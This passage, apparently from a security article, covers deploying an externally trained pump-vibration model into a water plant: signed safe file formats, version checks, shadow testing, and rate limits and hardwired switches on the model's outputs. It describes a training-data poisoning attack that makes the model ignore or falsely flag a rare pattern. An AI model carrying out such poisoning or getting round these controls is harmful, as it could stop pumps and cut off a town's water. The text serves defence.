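All of this is software, so it is not hard enforcement. In the prototype, the PC that receives outside requests can also write to the control system, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in step 1 may be able to skip the other five. Zhao and colleagues also let an optimization program installed on that PC skip step 1, on the grounds that only the system's manager can install it. If that program is an AI model trained elsewhere, the plant needs a good reason to trust it.

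### A vibration model moves inside

Suppose the plant has 50 pumps with three vibration sensors each, and every sensor takes 20,000 two-byte samples a second. Together they produce 48 Mbit/s, more than seven times the rest of the plant's data, so the plant exports only a ten-second recording from each sensor every hour. A team outside trains a model on these recordings in the replica. The model then has to run on a server inside the plant, where it can receive the sensor data continuously.

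**Signing.** The team saves the model in a format that holds only numbers and a description of the model's layers. Some common formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens them, and the plant should refuse them. A second person reviews the test results and signs the file with a key kept on a device separate from the training server, because anyone who took over that server could otherwise use the key to sign any file.

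A switched gateway at 1 Gbit/s can carry the 20-megabyte file in under a second, so it needs to allow traffic into the plant only briefly. The file arrives on an intake server that has no connection to the PLCs.

The intake server verifies the signature with a public key that an engineer loaded by hand. It also checks the file's size and structure and confirms that its version number is higher than the current model's. Without the version check, an attacker could resend an old, correctly signed model with a known fault.

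**Testing.** Engineers run the new model on recordings that never left the plant, including some from pumps that later failed. They then run it alongside the old model for a few weeks while nobody acts on its results.

**Installation.** An engineer on site approves the change and keeps the old version ready to restore. The inside server sends the new model's fingerprint over the outward link, so the team outside can see which version is running.

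A model can pass every one of these steps and still be dangerous. An attacker who controls the replica can't send packets back through the outward diode, but can still affect the plant by altering the recordings used to train the model. The model could learn to ignore a certain vibration pattern, or to report a fault whenever it appears, and the team would sign it without knowing about the tampering. Tests are unlikely to find the problem if the pattern is rare. If it occurs in one recording in a million, a test with 10,000 recordings has about a 1% chance of including it.

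The works therefore has to limit what the model's output can affect. The safest choice is to show a wear score on a screen and let an engineer decide what to do. The server can then receive the vibration data through its own small diode, so neither the model nor anything hidden in its file can reach the PLCs.

If the model has to act, for example by slowing a worn pump, fixed rules in the control system should check its output before it reaches the motor. NAMUR's recommendation NE 194 describes an interface with such checks for external control programs. According to NAMUR, it includes limits on values and on how fast they change, a check for frozen values, a watchdog that detects when the program stops responding, and fallback logic for switching the program off.

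The works could let the model slow one pump at a time, to no less than 80% of normal speed and by no more than two percentage points a minute. If a corrupted model flagged faults in every pump, it would then need ten minutes to slow a single pump to 80%, and the operators could switch the model off in the meantime. Without these limits, it could stop all 50 pumps at once and cut off the town's water. The limits don't help when the model misses a failing pump, so each pump should also keep its simple vibration switch, which is wired directly to the motor and stops the pump at a fixed vibration level regardless of the model's output.
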